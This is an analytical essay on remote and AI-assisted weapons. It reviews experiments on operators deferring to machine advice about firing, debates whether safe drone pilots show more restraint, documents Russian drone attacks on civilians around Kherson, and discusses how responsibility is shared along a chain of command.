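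The governor may also change how carefully operators check attacks. As an invented example, suppose that operators working alone stop 90 of every 100 unlawful attacks, and that the governor would stop 80% of those they miss. If the operators stay equally careful, two unlawful attacks go ahead instead of ten. If they start to assume that any attack the governor permits is lawful, they may stop only 40. The governor would then stop 48 of the remaining 60, and 12 would go ahead, two more than without it. In this example, the governor reduces the number of unlawful attacks that go ahead only if operators still stop more than half on their own.

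Operators might also lose the ability to judge such cases over time. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral deskilling", a term they take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. On this view, ethical judgement is a skill, so people who leave it to a machine lose practice and are worse off when the machine has no answer. This is plausible, but testing it would take years of observation.

*Who is controlling whom?* defends an arrangement somewhat like a governor, in which a person acts and an AI controls what that person does. In the more familiar arrangement, a person supervises a machine that may be too fast to understand, and the person can become a "moral scapegoat" for its mistakes. If a person does the killing, the act is tied more closely to someone who can be morally responsible. But that person must be able to disagree with the AI, or they would become a scapegoat for its orders.

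Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation, but no armed force is publicly known to have fielded one. Armies have instead adopted software that helps them attack more targets by finding and recommending them. In 2023, Salatino, Prével and colleagues observed in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* that researchers had concentrated on giving machines ethical rules and had paid little attention to how machines influence people's ethical behaviour.

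### Random advice about whom to kill

The most alarming evidence comes from two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

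The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it could be wrong. Participants did not know that its advice was random, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
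| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Accuracy dropped only in the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so accuracy across all rounds of the first experiment was about 63%, which is still a large loss from advice that contained no information.

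The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, participants deferred as often to a projected image as to a life-sized machine in the room. In the second, they changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Real decision support systems usually look more like the text box, and their lack of a face would probably not keep operators from deferring to them.

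The participants had some reason to defer. They had to answer from memory about an image they had seen for under a second, and on average they were only about 55% confident. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 out of 5 and their own as 2.85. If the robot had been that much better, changing their answers would have been sensible. Their mistake was to rate it so highly without having seen its record. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred to it more, which fits automation bias better than the moral buffer.

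However, participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. The stakes of each kind of mistake seem to have influenced them, but the robot still led them to reverse many of their decisions.

### Cadets who could check the advice

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, who were all 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

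Cadets switched less often than civilians, although the paper's figures differ between its summary tables (14% against 23%) and its text (6.5% against 11.6%). To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

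The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the civilians' rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Operators should give more weight to recommendations from a better-tested system, as the cadets did. The result suggests that telling people about a system's testing can help if they know how to use the information.

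West Point's training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. Researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also got 77% of their practice answers correct, against 52% for the civilians, and knew more about AI. People who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure.

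Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates distrust, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

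### Labels that made no difference

In an Australian study, labels on video clips had no significant effect. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 military cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone approached with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips were labelled correctly, some incorrectly and some not at all.

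The first 54 cadets saw clear video and made the correct decision 77.6% of the time. Because the labels had made no difference, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27 cadets, expecting them to rely more on the labels. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. In one set of blurred clips, cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%), but this difference could be due to chance.

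Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets could see well enough to trust their own eyes. This explains the clips with a phone or a gun well, since the cadets were usually right about those, but not the clips with the camera, which had an unusual shape. In the researchers' model, when a person in military clothing has an incorrect label, the chance of a correct decision is 94% if the person holds a rifle and 32% if the person holds a camera. So about two in three cadets would shoot the person with the camera, and four in five would in the blurred version. The cadets needed help with the camera clips, but correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions.

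The cadets may have had good reason to ignore the labels. Many said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. If correct and incorrect labels were about equally common, the labels were no better than a coin toss, which would make them about as poor as the advice in Holbrook's experiments. But the cadets could discover that a label was wrong by comparing it with the object on the screen, while Holbrook's participants never found out when the advice was wrong.

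The blurred round had only 27 cadets, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The cadets' reports also differed from their behavior. In 45.2% of responses about incorrect labels in the blurred clips, cadets said the label had made their decision worse. The incorrect labels may have confused them without changing many decisions, or changed decisions in both directions.

### Advice about whose lives to save

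Operators sometimes need advice on values as well as facts, and they cannot check advice on values against a picture. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in simulated command exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to saving all the soldiers by sacrificing all the civilians (about four million). The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot had about the same influence as the human adviser (49% and 48%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer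 again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer.

It is hard to tell how much of this was deference. Good advice on a moral question can point out something a person had overlooked, and changing one's mind for that reason is part of deliberating. But the cadets received no new facts between their answers, and almost everyone who changed their answer once changed it again when the advice was reversed. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers kept asking. The robot does not seem to have had special influence, since a human adviser swayed the cadets as much.

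### Feeling less responsible

In a pilot study, Salatino and colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy examined how a machine's help affects cadets' sense of responsibility. The 31 cadets played drone operators and viewed a grid showing their own troops and sometimes an enemy. If they held fire when there was an enemy, they would lose five of their own troops. If they attacked, they would kill the enemy but might also kill 10, 20 or 30 of their own troops, with a probability that depended on how close those troops were.

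The cadets first worked with only a basic visual aid. In other rounds, software also showed them the risk on a scale, or recommended the choice with lower expected losses. For example, if 20 troops each faced a 40% risk, the expected loss from an attack was eight troops, so the software recommended holding fire. At a 20% risk, the expected loss was four, and the software recommended attacking.

The software did not significantly affect how often the cadets attacked, but it did affect how responsible they felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with the basic aid to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with a recommendation, though 59 still means they felt largely responsible.

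The pilot also measured the cadets' sense of agency indirectly. After each choice, the cadets heard a tone and estimated how long it had taken to arrive. People tend to perceive a shorter gap when they feel they caused the result. The cadets underestimated the gap by 119 milliseconds in the morally difficult cases and by about 146 in the easy ones, which suggests a weaker sense of agency when the decision was hard. The software did not significantly affect this measure.

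In a later version of the task, the cadets had an aggressive AI, a cautious one or none. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports that the AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and that they felt less responsible with either AI. The indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in difficult cases, the opposite of the earlier result, so the two studies don't establish whether difficult decisions make operators feel more or less like the cause of what happens. The fall in stated responsibility is more reliable because it appeared in both studies.

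The moral buffer appeared again in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), a study of 36 cadets and officers. They rated their responsibility at 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 when they decided with an AI. They also felt slightly less responsible when they had four seconds to decide (70.8) than when they had 15 (73.3). The study reports that neither the AI nor the deadline affected how often they attacked, so the moral buffer seems to have changed how responsible they felt more than what they did.

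### When only one option is left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software limits the actions people can choose. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

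People left with one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause it. Removing four bad options from six, which still left people a choice, did not significantly change how responsible they felt.

Removing options didn't improve decisions either, until only one was left. People with a single option chose more accurately and quickly than everyone else, because the AI had already selected the safe action in the first nine emergencies. In this experiment, software improved safety only when it left the person with almost nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring human oversight makes sense in such a case.

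In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with six options had no more power to save the drone than people with one, but they felt more responsible afterwards. Having several options evidently made them feel in control, even though none could prevent the crash. Designers could exploit this by offering useless alternatives, which Faas and colleagues call "pseudo-choices", so that an operator accepts responsibility for an outcome the software has already determined.

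The people overseeing the delivery drone rarely rejected every action, probably because doing nothing could not solve the emergency. When a weapon operator is given one recommended target, however, refusing to fire usually changes the outcome, since the person on the screen survives for the moment. "Approve or refuse" can therefore be a real choice for a weapon operator, even when it would not be one for someone trying to save a falling drone, unless the software will fire anyway after the operator refuses.

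### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because people defer most when a task is hard and they can't check the advice. Holbrook's participants relied on a fading memory, so the robot's advice was their only new evidence. The West Point cadets could look at the wings again, and the Australian cadets could watch the object in a person's hands for several seconds. In the field, a Reaper crew can often zoom in or wait, but an FPV pilot whose video is breaking up may have little evidence except the software's label.

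People also need time to check automated advice. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Training and information about reliability can help, but only if people have a chance to use them. For example, a cadet who knows that a system is still being tested will look more carefully, but that helps little if the image is blurred.

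The studies also measure different things, which should be kept apart. *Performance* is how often people make the right decision. *Felt responsibility* is how much they think the result was their doing. *Actual control* is whether they could have changed the result if they had a good reason to.

| Study | Performance | Felt responsibility | Actual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Fell sharply when random advice disagreed | Not reported | Participants always made the final choice |
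| Salatino and colleagues (pilot) | Changed little | Fell as the software did more | Cadets always made the final choice |
| Faas and colleagues, one option left | Rose | Fell | The software removed nearly all of it |

Holbrook's participants could have ignored the robot every time. They had full control in this sense and still made worse decisions, so leaving the final decision to a person does not guarantee a good one. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible even though nobody had taken the decision away from them, so their ratings do not show a loss of control.

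Approval rates can't measure control either. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two operators each approve 980. One operator finds and rejects all 20 mistakes. The other rejects every fiftieth recommendation to look careful and, on average, approves between 19 and 20 of the mistakes. To tell the two apart, an army could plant known mistakes in a simulator and count how many each operator catches, using the same pictures, software and deadlines that operators have in combat.

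## Do operators who are safe and see clearly show more restraint?

Some defenders of remote weapons think safe operators will treat people better than soldiers in danger do, because operators never have to shoot first to stay alive. In the war in Ukraine, thousands of operators have had a close view of individual people, which some have used to accept surrenders and others to hunt civilians.

### The argument for safety

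The American philosopher Bradley Strawser gave the best-known version of this argument in *Moral Predators* (2010). He mainly argued that it is wrong to order soldiers to take a deadly risk that a just mission does not require. But he also expected the operator's safety to protect people on the ground, because a pilot who risks only a machine can take longer to make sure that a target is a fighter.

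Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, made a similar argument about autonomous robots. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so engineers can program it to hold fire when in doubt. It also feels no fear or anger. A human operator gets only part of this benefit, because a pilot in Nevada has no reason to fear the man on the screen but may be angry at him for shooting at American troops.

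A simple model shows how much an operator's safety could matter. Let *p* be the probability that a figure on the screen is a hostile fighter, *L* the harm if the operator spares a fighter, and *C* the harm of killing someone harmless. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

| Who decides | *L* | *C* | How sure they need to be |
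|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier who will die if he spares a real fighter | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A remote pilot, with nobody else in danger | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
| A remote pilot supporting a soldier who will die if the fighter lives | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The figures are invented, and the law of war doesn't let anyone fire on a 50 percent chance that the target is hostile. But the model captures Strawser's idea that a safe pilot can demand much stronger evidence before firing. It also shows that the pilot's own safety makes no difference once somebody else's life depends on the shot. The Predator crew at Uruzgan believed it was in this position.

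Marcus Schulzke argues, as Rebera and Wood explain in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025), that armed forces can fairly impose rules on remote pilots that would be too demanding for infantry, because the pilots can rest between missions and can usually delay a decision without risking injury. Rebera and Wood would rather rely on character than on rules, but they agree that safe operators ought to get hard decisions right more often, and that they have fewer excuses when they don't.

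### What soldiers in danger told the Army

The argument that safe operators show more restraint usually rests on a survey of troops who were in danger. In 2006 the U.S. Army's Mental Health Advisory Team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and about 10% admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

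Arkin cited these results to show how far human soldiers fall short, and they do show that. But the team did not survey drone crews, who might have given the same answers. The marines' attitudes may also have come from their training or the wider mood of the war.

Another of the survey's findings is more useful to Strawser. Troops who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or had signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. If combat makes people behave worse, keeping them out of it might help. However, troops who see the most combat may also meet the most civilians, and have more opportunities to mistreat them. Much of what the troops surveyed admitted to, such as hitting someone or wrecking a house during a search, is also impossible for a Reaper pilot, who can do little to people on the ground except watch or attack them.

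### Pilots whom the enemy is hunting

Few FPV pilots are safe in the way Strawser's argument assumes. Under the January values of Ukraine's points scheme, a unit earned about twice as much for killing a drone operator as for killing an ordinary soldier. Hromadske's *Russians are just lying there* describes a Ukrainian pilot, Oleksandr, who drops explosives from small quadcopters in the Donetsk region and works from "zero positions" at the line of contact. Rebera and Wood note that American drone units at forward bases in Afghanistan could also come under mortar fire during a mission.

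A pilot can be in danger, though, without being in danger from his target. A pilot in a cellar near the front may be afraid of the next Russian bomb, but a man on a bicycle ten kilometres away can't hurt him, so the pilot still has no need to shoot first. He does lose some of the calm and patience that safety is supposed to bring, and he may want to finish the flight before the enemy finds his position.

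### Strikes that crews called off

Most known cases of restraint come from crews of large aircraft, such as the people Joseph Campo interviewed and the British crew in Afghanistan. Captain Andy's case fits Strawser's argument particularly well, because the controller who sent the wrong coordinates was under fire, while the crew that caught the mistake was safe.

These cases show that safe crews sometimes hold fire, but not that they do so because they are safe. To show that, Campo would have needed to ask the same questions of people in danger, such as helicopter crews or infantry, and to know how many doubtful strikes each group had faced.

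There is less evidence about FPV pilots. The Week's *Russian drone aborts strike after seeing civilians* (2025) describes a video in which a Russian drone breaks off its attack on a yellow car at the last second. A man gets out and points towards a Ukrainian position, where the drone then hits an excavator. Russian accounts shared the video widely and it suited them, so it is weak evidence of how Russian pilots usually behave. If the video is genuine, it shows that an FPV pilot can recognise civilians in the final seconds of an attack and still turn away.

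### Surrendering to a machine

A soldier surrendering to a drone has nobody to hand his rifle to, and the drone can't guard him. In late 2022, Ukraine published instructions for surrendering to a drone, and some soldiers have since done so.

Rebera and Wood describe Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee who surrendered to Ukrainian drone pilots in 2023. Their drones had chased him up and down his trench before he came out, raised his hands and begged the pilots to spare him. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered his capture, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact with him said that Anitin was an enemy who had killed Ukrainians, but added, "I still felt sorry for him."

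This case had several features that optimists predict. The pilots could see what Anitin was doing, he could not hurt them, and they had time to ask someone else. Ukraine had not yet begun to award points for captures, so the pilots could not earn any by sparing him.

Ground robots have taken prisoners too. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots and drones without any Ukrainian infantry present. One robot had blown up at their dugout, and when a second approached, they held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The robots' operators could let the soldiers live at no risk to themselves, whereas infantry would have had to walk up to armed men who might change their minds. But the account comes from the brigade, which had good reason to publicise it, and nobody has published a count of the soldiers who tried to surrender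 to a machine and died.

### Do military virtues survive?

Restraint in war depends partly on character, because no rulebook covers every situation and soldiers often have no time to consult one. Sparrow, a philosopher who had earlier called for displays that convey what is at stake, doubted in *War without virtue?* (2013) that remote operators could develop the character that armies value.

Sparrow's main concern was courage. Even artillery gunners and bomber crews run some risk of death, but a Reaper crew at home runs none, so its members neither need physical courage nor get to practise it. He thought that moral courage, the willingness to do what is right despite the disapproval of others, might depend on physical courage, because fear of injury may paralyse a person when moral courage is most needed. Loyalty means accepting risks and sacrifices for others, which is hard to do from an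 office. A sense of honour, the concern to live up to one's ideals, helps to stop soldiers from attacking civilians. Sparrow also doubted that a screen could convey enough of a target's humanity for the operator to feel the compassion that mercy requires.

Rebera and Wood reply that he defines these virtues too narrowly. Drone pilots can fear disgrace and letting their comrades down, which soldiers often fear more than death. They can also be loyal to troops hundreds of miles away. As for mercy, people feel compassion for strangers they have never seen, and Anitin's captor felt it for a man who had been his target minutes before. Rebera and Wood conclude that the conduct of Ukraine's drone pilots has "clearly demonstrated" that the martial virtues still matter.

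The Anitin case doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Sparrow was writing about operators in complete safety, and Rebera and Wood acknowledge that his arguments don't fit pilots near the front. The courage and loyalty of such pilots therefore can't show that a crew in Nevada has these virtues. Anitin's surrender is better evidence about mercy, because Sparrow's doubts about mercy concerned the screen, which Ukrainian pilots also use. It refutes the claim that a screen makes compassion impossible, but one case can't show that compassion is common.

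It is also debatable whether sparing Anitin was an act of mercy. Mercy means choosing not to inflict a harm that would have been justified, and the law forbids attacking a soldier who is clearly surrendering. If his surrender was clear, the pilots only did their duty. But they seem to have gone a little further, since they suspected a trap and waited anyway.

Other Ukrainian crews have shown a different attitude. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes a team that watched a Russian soldier creep towards Ukrainian lines, apparently unaware of the drone above him. The pilot dropped a bomb on him, and the command post celebrated briefly before moving on. The soldier was a lawful target, and people can celebrate a hit without being cruel. Even so, the team's reaction is a reason not to assume that Anitin's captors were typical.

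Rebera and Wood's examples don't address another of Sparrow's points, that honour is a social virtue because soldiers learn what it requires largely from their role models and peers. Pilots in a unit that praises them for taking prisoners will learn a different idea of a good pilot from those in a unit that posts videos of burning ambulances.

### Drones and jets over Afghanistan

In one study of air strikes in Afghanistan, crews of remotely piloted aircraft harmed civilians more often than crews of fighter jets, the opposite of what we would expect if safety improved judgement. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American military research organisation, reported the result in *Drone Strikes* (2013), using classified data from mid-2010 to mid-2011. A drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. When civilians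 were hurt, the number of casualties per incident was about the same for both.

Since the number of casualties per incident was similar, the difference probably lies in which targets the crews attacked, or when, rather than in the drones having more destructive weapons. In a related article, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, pointed to training. Fighter pilots may have had more training in avoiding civilian casualties, while the demand for drone missions left drone crews little time for it.

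Differences between the missions could explain some of the gap. Suppose that strikes harm civilians 1% of the time in open country and 10% of the time in villages, whether a drone or a jet carries them out. If drones attacked mostly in villages and jets mostly in open country, drones would look worse even if their crews were just as careful. But for location alone to produce a tenfold difference, every drone strike would have to be in a village and every jet strike in open country. The missions would have to differ enormously, or the risk would have to vary more than tenfold from place to place.

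Better counting could also explain some of the difference. Jet pilots seldom stay to check the result, so the military may have missed more of the civilians they killed. The underlying figures are secret, so other researchers cannot test either explanation. The study also covers only one year of one war, and crews' training may have improved since.

Even with these uncertainties, the result is a serious problem for Strawser's prediction. The drone crews were safer than the jet pilots and could usually watch for longer, but they did not have a better record. The Uruzgan strike, which took place a few months before Lewis's data begin, fits this pattern.

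### Hunting civilians around Kherson

Lewis's crews presumably killed most of those civilians by mistake, but Russian drone pilots have killed civilians on purpose around Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the river Dnipro. Russian forces hold the left bank and have flown drones across the river to attack people on the right bank since July 2024.

*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, is based on interviews with 91 people from the area and more than 300 videos of attacks, 124 of which investigators matched to a location. Most of the attacks took place in daylight. In the incidents the commission investigated, the targets were visibly civilian, and it found no soldiers or military equipment nearby. The commission concluded that the operators could see their victims clearly and meant to hit them. It classed the attacks as war crimes and as murder, a crime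 against humanity, and found that their main purpose was to spread terror.

Most of these drones were ordinary commercial quadcopters that Russian forces had modified to drop explosives. Unlike most FPV drones, they can hover and fly home, so their pilots could wait or change their minds without losing the drone. In January 2025 a 33-year-old man hid from one under a tree. It stopped above him and dropped its bomb, wounding him in the leg. Some operators following cars waited until the driver stopped and the passengers opened the doors, which probably made the explosion deadlier. These operators used the ability to wait to kill more effectively, though optimists count that ability as a reason to trust safe operators.

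Russian Telegram channels posted footage from the drones, often with music and mocking captions. After a 23-year-old woman was hurt while cycling into the city, one channel wrote that she was severely injured "for now" and added a smiley face.

The commission's later *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) documents attacks along about 300 kilometres of the river, up from about 100 in its earlier findings. It describes pilots who used one drone to break a hole in a roof, a second to drop explosives through it, and others to keep people from putting out the fire. A woman stopped hanging out her laundry because it would show that somebody lived in the house. Witnesses in one region said that some drones came from in or near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia occupies. A resident thought the pilots knew that nobody would fire at the plant.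 If so, those pilots were probably much safer than most other small-drone pilots.

Krikunenko's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* (2026) reports that T4P, an initiative that documents war crimes in Ukraine, had logged 4,137 FPV drone attacks by August 2026. Of these, 1,717 (about 42%) killed, injured or otherwise harmed people. These attacks took place in several regions, not only around Kherson. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, has the most recent monthly figures.

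| What the figures count | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range drone attacks in three regions along the Dnipro, July 2024 to October 2025 (local authorities) | Over 200 | Over 2,000 |
| Short-range drone attacks in all of Ukraine, from the 2022 invasion to August 2026 (Ukraine's prosecutor general) | 967 | Nearly 7,000 harmed |
| Short-range drone attacks in all of Ukraine, October 2026 (UN monitors) | 68 | 380 |
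| All weapons in the Kherson region, October 2026 (UN monitors) | 6 | 105 |

The Kherson total for October was lower than in previous months, and the UN monitors think this was partly because of a temporary local ceasefire. During the ceasefire, they recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, although mines continued to hurt people. Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says* (2026) reported that the attacks then resumed. According to Mukhina's *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (2026), the governor said in late October that drones struck the region up to 6,500 times a week. The pause suggests that the pilots could stop when their side wanted them to.

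### Forty seconds and fifteen seconds

An attack in Kherson in August 2026 shows how much a pilot can see. An FPV drone chased a 52-year-old vegetable seller named Yurii around his truck for nearly 40 seconds. The Standard's *Ukrainian man survives drone hunt in Kherson market after 40 second chase* describes how he held up garlic and pointed to his vegetables, hoping the pilot would realise he was a civilian. The drone repeatedly changed direction to follow him, circled and then dived. He was injured but survived.

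The other attack was near Kramatorsk, in the Donetsk region. Meduza's *Russian military publishes video of drone strike on unarmed cyclist in Donetsk* (2026) describes a man cycling along a road who sees the drone ahead, stops, backs away and tries to get off his bicycle before the drone hits him. Scripps News' *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (2026) estimates that the pilot had about 15 seconds to look at him.

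Krikunenko warns that a camera alone does not prove intent. Investigators have to establish what the pilot could see, what else was nearby and whether the pilot had any reason to think the person was a soldier. Russian troops were within ten miles of Kramatorsk, and a pilot who expected to find only soldiers there might have mistaken the vegetable seller, who was cycling, for one. That would not excuse the pilot if he made no effort to check, but it would be a different failing from knowingly killing a civilian. The Kherson attacks are much harder to explain as mistakes, because they went on for so long and hit so many people who were obviously going about their daily lives.

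### Russia's response

Russia denies targeting civilians. It does not recognise the UN commission and left 35 of its written requests for access, information and meetings unanswered. Russia has accused Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in Russian-occupied areas. The commission investigated but could not reach a conclusion, because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia. There is therefore too little evidence to compare the restraint of the two sides' pilots overall.

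Responses to individual attacks have been inconsistent. The Russian army that posted the cyclist video captioned it as the destruction of "enemy personnel". It deleted the video two days later, after independent journalists drew attention to it, but left the caption up. Russian channels admitted that a drone had attacked the vegetable seller but claimed, without offering evidence, that his truck carried "dual-use goods" and that he had links to the Ukrainian army. Even if these claims were true, the pilot would have needed to know this before attacking, and nobody has shown that he did.

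### Is it enough to see a person?

The Kherson pilots could have turned away, and they could see that their targets were civilians. They seem to have met both the control condition and the knowledge condition, which is why it makes sense to blame them. The two conditions may be necessary for a responsible decision, but people who meet them can still decide to do something terrible.

The model of the safe pilot leads to the same conclusion. Safety lowers *L*, the loss from holding fire, but *C* depends on how much the pilot cares about killing someone harmless. If he gives a civilian's death a hundredth of its proper weight, *C* falls from 1 to 0.01, and he will fire at anyone who is more than 9% likely to be a fighter. A frightened soldier who cares about civilians would wait until he was 50% sure that the target was a fighter. If the pilot aims to spread terror, he counts a civilian's death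 as a success, so being sure that the target is harmless gives him no reason to hold fire.

Royakkers and van Est could reply that the pilots saw their victims clearly but were not vividly aware of what was at stake, and that this awareness would have restrained them. Perhaps the pilots thought of the figures on their screens as prey. The captions about "hunters", and the pig's nose that one channel added to a video of a burning house, dehumanise the victims.

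This may be true of some pilots. The captions don't show whether it is, because the person who wrote a caption may not have flown the drone. The commission attributes the channels to the units or to people close to them. A pilot could have followed instructions for months without thinking about who was dying.

However, the purpose of the attacks makes this a poor explanation of the campaign as a whole. To terrorise people, its organisers had to understand that those people could feel fear, loved their families and would leave their homes to protect them. Pilots who waited for the car doors to open were also responding closely to facts about the people inside. If vivid awareness means grasping that real people will suffer, in a way that affects the decision, then some of these pilots probably had it, and the suffering they expected gave them a reason to attack.

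Royakkers and van Est could define vivid awareness more strictly, so that a person has it only if they count the victim's suffering as a reason *against* the attack. The Kherson pilots would then lack it. But awareness would now include caring about the victim, so it would be unsurprising that people who have it show restraint. The stricter definition would also make awareness a poor test of responsibility, because it would excuse anyone too cruel to care about the victim, just as the original "cubicle warrior" argument would have excused an infantryman because of his hatred.

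The reply is more convincing as a claim about careless or detached operators, who might hold fire if a better display made them think about the person on the screen. It would do little to restrain a pilot who is looking for civilians to attack, and might even help him find them.

Both armies use the same Chinese quadcopters, so the equipment alone is unlikely to explain why some pilots accept surrenders and others chase people through a market. The pilots' orders may explain more of the difference. When Anitin raised his hands, the pilots' officers told them to take him alive. In Kherson, the UN commission found no sign that Russian commanders had tried to stop the attacks.

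## How is responsibility shared between operators and those who command them?

The officers who ordered Ruslan Anitin's capture deserve some of the credit for sparing him. Likewise, when a pilot kills someone he should have spared, his superiors may deserve some of the blame. Their share depends on what each person involved in the strike knew and could have changed.

### Who decides what?

Suppose an American Reaper crew kills a man in a house an hour after he enters it. At least six kinds of people helped cause his death.

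| Person | What they control | What they know best | What they usually leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether the strike goes ahead, and how much doubt to accept | The wider battle and the intelligence reports | What the video shows |
| Analyst | The words in which others hear about the scene | Details of the video | Whether to attack |
| Legal adviser | Advice to the commander | The rules | Whether the reported facts are true |
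| Pilot | When to fire, and whether to hold fire | The video and the attack message | Why the man became a target |
| Sensor operator | Where the laser points until impact | The closest view of the house | Whether the strike is justified |
| Designer | What everyone can see, and how fast they can stop | The system's limits | Every particular strike |

Suppose also that the strike is justified only if four things are true: the intelligence is sound, the man on the screen is the man it describes, he is still in the house, and nobody else is inside. A different person checks each point, is 90% sure of it, and considers that good enough. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. All four people might refuse to go ahead at 66%, but none of them sees that figure.

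The commander is supposed to combine what others report. But if everyone reports a plain "yes", the commander doesn't learn of their doubts, as happened at Uruzgan.

Adding people can also make each of them less careful. As a hypothetical example, suppose five people could each catch the same mistake. If each behaves as though nobody else were checking and catches it half the time, about 3% of such mistakes get past all five (0.5⁵). If each relies on the others and catches it one time in ten, 59% get through (0.9⁵), more than the 50% that would get past one careful person. A long list of approvals is therefore poor evidence of how much thought went into a strike.

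One remedy is to require a single person to state the whole case for a strike, including any doubts, before the launch. *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, a booklet that the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call publishes for Ukrainian forces, recommends recording how people reached each decision and the legal justification for the target. Such a record would help investigators, but it would help the people in a targeted house only if somebody did the reasoning before the strike rather than while filling in the log.

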